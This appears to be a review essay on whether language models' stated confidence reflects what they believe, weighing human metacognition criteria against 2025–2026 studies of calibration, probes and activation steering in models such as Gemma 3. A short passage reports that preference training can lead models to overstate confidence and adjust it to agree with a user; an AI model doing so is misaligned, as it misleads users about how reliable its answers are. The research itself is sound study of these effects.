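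Even a confidence measure that tracks a model's accuracy very well is weak evidence of what the model believes, because an outside predictor can track accuracy too. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), researchers trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict which of their own and each other's answers were right. Qwen predicted Llama's accuracy better than Llama did. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, built a simple classifier that counted features such as "maybe" and "wait" in what a model wrote while judging whether it could answer a question. On three of six benchmarks, the classifier predicted the model's accuracy better than the model's own judgment did. Nobody would call the classifier's output the model's belief, so this criterion can test whether a confidence measure for a language model is useful, but not whether it measures belief.

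### Missing little and including little that is irrelevant

In people, this criterion depends on a distinction between conscious and unconscious knowledge, which researchers can at least approximate using reports and behavior. They have no accepted way to draw that distinction in a language model. They can still specify some information, such as whether the model knows a particular fact, and ask how much of it a measure captures and what else affects the measure.

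*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) reports that models tended to rate their confidence 5 when a question was about someone or something famous and 3 when it was about something obscure. Among the obscure questions, confidence was slightly higher when the model had earlier known the specific fact, but this explained only about 2% of the variation. The ratings of GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama depended more on fame than on knowledge, so they reflected a good deal that was irrelevant.

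Showing that a measure misses something relevant is harder. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, activations recorded just before Gemma 3 answered could predict both its stated confidence and its token probability. Given the activations, neither measure helped much in predicting the other. But the activations predicted whether the answer was right no better than token probability did, so whatever the two measures missed may not have been about accuracy. The criterion can be applied to language models with changes, since researchers must first specify which information counts as relevant.

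### Resisting bias

A person who sees the same item twice may remember it or be more tired the second time. With a model, researchers can keep the question and answer the same and change one other thing. Meyer and colleagues asked for confidence in the same answers using differently worded prompts that had the same meaning. The ratings shifted by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. If someone had accepted only answers rated at least 80%, changing the prompt would have reversed 4% to 9% of the decisions to accept or reject an answer.

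The choice of scale can have a larger effect. When Kumaran asked Gemma 4 31B to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 on MMLU-Pro questions, it gave a rating of 100 for more than 98% of them, although it had used a wider range of ratings when asked for labels.

Researchers can also change who seems to have given the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares models' confidence in the same answer when it is presented as the model's own and when it is presented as the user's. Models were generally more confident in answers presented as their own, whether right or wrong. For some wrong answers, confidence was near 0 when the answer seemed to come from the user and as high as 60% when it seemed to come from the model. A small difference could be sensible, because people can reasonably treat having chosen an answer as evidence for it, and a model that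 is usually right could do the same. A difference of 60 points is hard to justify in this way.

Researchers can also apply this criterion to language models, and more strictly than they can to people. In both cases, if two wordings produce different ratings, at least one is biased, but the difference doesn't show which.

### Giving a reason to be honest

Bets can give people a reason to reveal what they think because people care about money. A prompt can mention points and penalties, but the model doesn't receive or lose anything. If it acts as if the stakes matter, that may be only because it has learned to follow instructions.

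The evidence suggests that models only loosely follow instructions to answer above a given level of confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, researchers told models to answer only if their confidence was above a certain threshold. GPT-4o declined more questions as the threshold rose. But at a threshold of about 46%, it was already as likely to decline as to answer when its confidence was 80%. (The researchers measured confidence by an adjusted token probability, so GPT-4o may have been using a different estimate.) The same prompt had little effect on Gemma 3, which declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. With the best of 20 paraphrases the researchers then tried, Gemma 3 declined every question at a threshold of 100%. We wouldn't expect the wording to matter so much if the model had a motive to do well.

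In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) had models play a game in which they could answer a question or pass it to a teammate, with the aim of getting as many right as possible between them. Nearly all the models passed more questions to better teammates. But some passed very few, even when the teammate had answered every earlier question correctly and passing every new question would have been the best strategy.

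Rewards during training are closer to real incentives because they change how a model behaves later. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several methods that reward a model for well-calibrated ratings. These methods worked better when researchers first trained the model on examples with suitable levels of confidence. But a bet is meant to reveal a belief that someone already has, whereas training changes the model, so its new ratings may be more useful without being a truer record of anything in the old one. This criterion therefore fails for stakes that exist only in a prompt, and applies to training only as a way to improve ratings.

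### Asking directly

Asking people how sure they are is a sensible default because they seem to have some access to their own states. A model's stated confidence might instead reflect what it has learned about which questions people find hard and how confident they usually sound. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) describes a skeptical view that all apparent metacognition in models imitates their training data.

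Moran and Whiting tested whether models have what they call individuated metacognition. A model has this if it can assess its own ability to answer a particular question, without attempting it, better than a signal shared with other models would allow. The researchers asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for yes-or-no judgments of whether they could answer individual questions from six benchmarks.

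Correlating these yes-or-no judgments directly would be misleading, because the result also depends on how often each model says yes. Suppose two models rank 100 questions identically by difficulty, but one says yes to the easiest 80 and the other only to the easiest 30. The ordinary correlation between their answers is 0.33. Moran and Whiting therefore used tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that a model says yes when a continuous hidden signal exceeds a threshold. It estimates the correlation between the hidden signals, which is 1 in this example.

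Moran and Whiting then used factor analysis, which looks for a small number of shared scales that could produce all the correlations. On general-knowledge questions, one scale accounted for about 55% of the variation in the models' hidden signals. The models seemed to share a rough idea of which questions were hard and to differ mainly in how readily they said yes. Law questions and the mixed questions in MMLU-Pro needed a few more scales. The mathematics and coding results didn't fit the method's assumptions well, so Moran and Whiting treat that part as exploratory.

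A shared scale doesn't by itself show a lack of self-knowledge, because the same questions may be hard for every model. Moran and Whiting also found that one scale accounted for about 68% of the variation in performance on the general-knowledge questions. The two scales correlated at 0.59, but the correlation fell to 0.23 when they left out questions on which nearly all the models agreed.

Their most direct test compared models in pairs. If one model says it can answer a question and another says it can't, the first should be more likely to get it right. They measured this with a correlation, which would be 0 if confidence were no help, and found 0.04 for general knowledge and 0.07 for one set of mathematics problems. For general knowledge, this small relationship disappeared when they compared only models with similar overall accuracy. It remained for the mathematics problems, but mainly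 between models trained to reason and models without that training. The reasoning models had often solved the problem while deciding whether they could.

In six of seven comparisons, the average judgment of all the models also predicted a model's accuracy better than 20 of that model's own judgments did. This is weaker evidence, because averaging many models can cancel out individual mistakes, so a model could have some private knowledge and still do worse than the group. The study used yes-or-no questions about what a model could do, so it can't rule out finer knowledge, or knowledge that becomes available only after the model answers.

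### Evidence that models have some access

Some experiments do find a small advantage for a model's own information. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or a different model's activations on the same question. There was little difference overall. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe that predicted one model's accuracy would usually predict the other's. On questions that only one of the two models got right, probes that used the model's own activations did about 5% better, though they had no advantage in mathematics.

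This suggests that a model has some private information about which facts it can recall, but a probe's success doesn't show that the model can report this information. Ackerman's game comes closer to showing this, because the models had to act on the information. Many models passed more often on questions they had earlier got wrong than on questions they had got right, even after Ackerman controlled for signs of difficulty such as topic and length. The correlations never exceeded 0.3, and few models showed the effect on all four sets of questions. Newer models tended to do better.

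*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that a model's explanations of its own answers help predict its behavior more than explanations from other models that gave the same answers do. Because this result concerns explanations rather than confidence ratings, it is only indirect evidence about whether a model can accurately estimate how likely it is to be right.

Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, write that models are worse than people at separating their own beliefs from a speaker's when interpreting an uncertain statement. If a model is asked about its own confidence, its answer might therefore partly reflect how sure people would be.

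Some models seem to have weak and inconsistent access to information about their own accuracy, so directness is not a reason to trust a model's report by default. It could be a reason in a particular case if researchers first showed that the report contained information specific to that model.

### Repeating the measurement

Rerunning a model is much easier than retesting a person. Each run can start without any memory of the last one, so practice and tiredness don't affect the results. Averaging over runs also addresses Keeling and Street's point that a single report is partly due to chance.

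A model can give the same result every time for reasons unrelated to how certain it is. At a temperature of 0, it always chooses the most probable token, so its ratings hardly vary however uncertain it may be. In Meyer and colleagues' experiment, one model made nine errors, and for four of them every additional answer agreed with the error. DeepSeek V4's ratings in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* averaged 88 and stayed so close to that value that they gave almost no information about individual answers.

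Language models, like people, have a general tendency to be confident that is quite stable. Moran and Whiting found that models that said yes more often than others on one benchmark tended to do so on other benchmarks, with a typical correlation of about 0.5. The criterion of repetition can therefore be applied to models, but repeating a test with different wordings is more informative than repeating it identically.

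### Agreement that a theory predicts

This criterion requires a theory that predicts the agreement. Before applying a theory from research on people, we need some reason to think that models form confidence in a similar way.

Steyvers and Peters describe several parallels between people and language models. One theory holds that people feel sure when the possible answers that occur to them agree, which resembles sampling agreement in a model. Both people and models tend to be overconfident, can be about equally good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, and improve with training. However, similar behavior can have different causes. Steyvers and Peters suggest that a model may not evaluate its own answer unless asked, whereas people are usually thought to form a separate, second-order representation of their decisions.

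If token probability is like the evidence in a first-order model, it shouldn't help identify which errors a language model can notice for itself. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* by asking Gemma 3 27B more than 7,000 trivia questions, then showing it its own answers and asking whether they were correct. The model rejected 32% of its wrong answers and 2% of its right ones. Among the wrong answers, token probability predicted which ones the model would reject no better than chance, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.48, compared with 0.74 for stated confidence.

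This fits the analogy well, but not perfectly. The evidence in a first-order model is about the world, such as which way some dots are moving, while token probability also depends on wording. Token probability is also a number that researchers read from the output. The model doesn't use that number when it generates the text that follows, although it may use whatever produced the number.

The same results support the idea that stated confidence is a second-order judgment. But a rating and a yes-or-no verdict on the same answer are almost the same question, so they could agree because they share a mistake. Gemma's ability to reject more wrong answers than right ones is better evidence, because agreement between the two judgments alone can't explain it. Even so, Gemma may only have kept processing the question after answering, as people do in the two-stage model, which doesn't require a separate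 faculty for judging answers.

### When does a model form its confidence?

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) examines Gemma 3's activations to test whether the model evaluates an answer before anyone asks for a rating. The paper focuses on the line break that follows the answer. A language model processes text from beginning to end, so its activations at the line break can't depend on a later request for confidence. If those activations affect the eventual rating, the model must have begun to assess its answer without being asked.

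The researchers changed the activations in several ways:

- They steered them towards high or low confidence, and the later ratings rose or fell.
- They hid the answer from the model, which made its ratings collapse, then restored only the activations at the line break. This partly restored the ratings.
- They replaced the activations with some from a different question that the model had been less sure about. The rating fell, although the question and answer in front of the model were the same.
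- They stopped the model from looking back at the question and answer when it gave its rating. This had no more effect than a control. Blocking its view of the line break did change the ratings, although only with a short prompt.

The same interventions had little or no effect one token later. Steering the activations from which the model produced its answer also had little or no effect, though we might expect it to change the rating if the rating were a readout of token probability. Six measures based on token probability explained 10% of the variation in ratings, while the activations after the answer explained 38%.

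This is strong evidence that Gemma's stated confidence involves a further assessment of the answer, and it counts against Steyvers and Peters' suggestion that models may need a prompt to make one. The second-order analogy therefore fits how the rating arises quite well, but it fits the rating's accuracy less well, since Gemma's stated confidence was no better a guide than token probability in the trivia experiment, with an area of 0.74 compared with 0.76.

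### Is training a kind of social pressure?

People sometimes change the confidence they state to suit a listener, and training could affect models in a comparable way. After a base model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people like, which is called post-training. Steyvers and Peters note that the people who compare answers tend to prefer those that don't express uncertainty. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks also give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. A model with a 10% chance of guessing correctly would then score 0.1 on average by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know".

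Post-training seems to make models overconfident. *BaseCal* (2026) cites evidence that both instruction training and training on human preferences have this effect. Some of the evidence on calibration concerns token probability, but Miao and Ungar also report that models trained to follow instructions overstate their confidence more than base models do. They took a steering pattern for confidence from each of three base models, and in all three families it changed what the trained version said. Post-training evidently did not erase the base model's way of representing confidence, though it may have changed how that representation affects the model's confidence ratings.

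This resembles a person whose public statements change while their private confidence stays the same, except that the person can still reveal that confidence in a private bet. Post-training changes the model itself, so there may be no setting in which it goes back to reporting as the base model would. The model may be more like a child who grows up in a family that admires certainty than an employee who is careful around a manager. The pressure explains a habit of sounding sure, but doesn't imply that the model is hiding a more accurate belief.

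Models also respond to their audience. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* describes how training on human preferences can lead a model to adjust its confidence to agree with a user. This is closer to ordinary social pressure, and researchers can test for it much as they do in people, by changing the audience while keeping the question the same.

### What changing the activations adds

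Researchers have changed people's confidence with magnetic pulses and rats' waiting times with drugs, but both methods affect many cells at once, and researchers can't repeat exactly the same trial without the pulse or drug. In a language model, they can repeat the same trial with and without a change, and they can change the activations at one position while leaving everything else alone. They can also move a state of low confidence from one trial to another, which no experiment on people comes close to doing.

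Intervention helps show whether a model uses a signal that researchers can detect, a question that brain recordings often leave open. In Gemma, probes detected information about confidence and accuracy at many positions where steering had no effect on ratings. Someone using only probes might have concluded that the model relied on all of this information. Intervention is therefore a better test than decoding alone of whether a signal affects a report. It also makes the last criterion, agreement that a theory predicts, the one that applies best to language models.

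Researchers can't determine what a signal means from intervention alone. For example, it could be an estimate of accuracy or only a readiness to commit to an answer. To distinguish these, they could change the model's evidence for an answer while keeping the rewards for answering the same, and then do the reverse. An estimate of accuracy should change with the evidence but not with the rewards.
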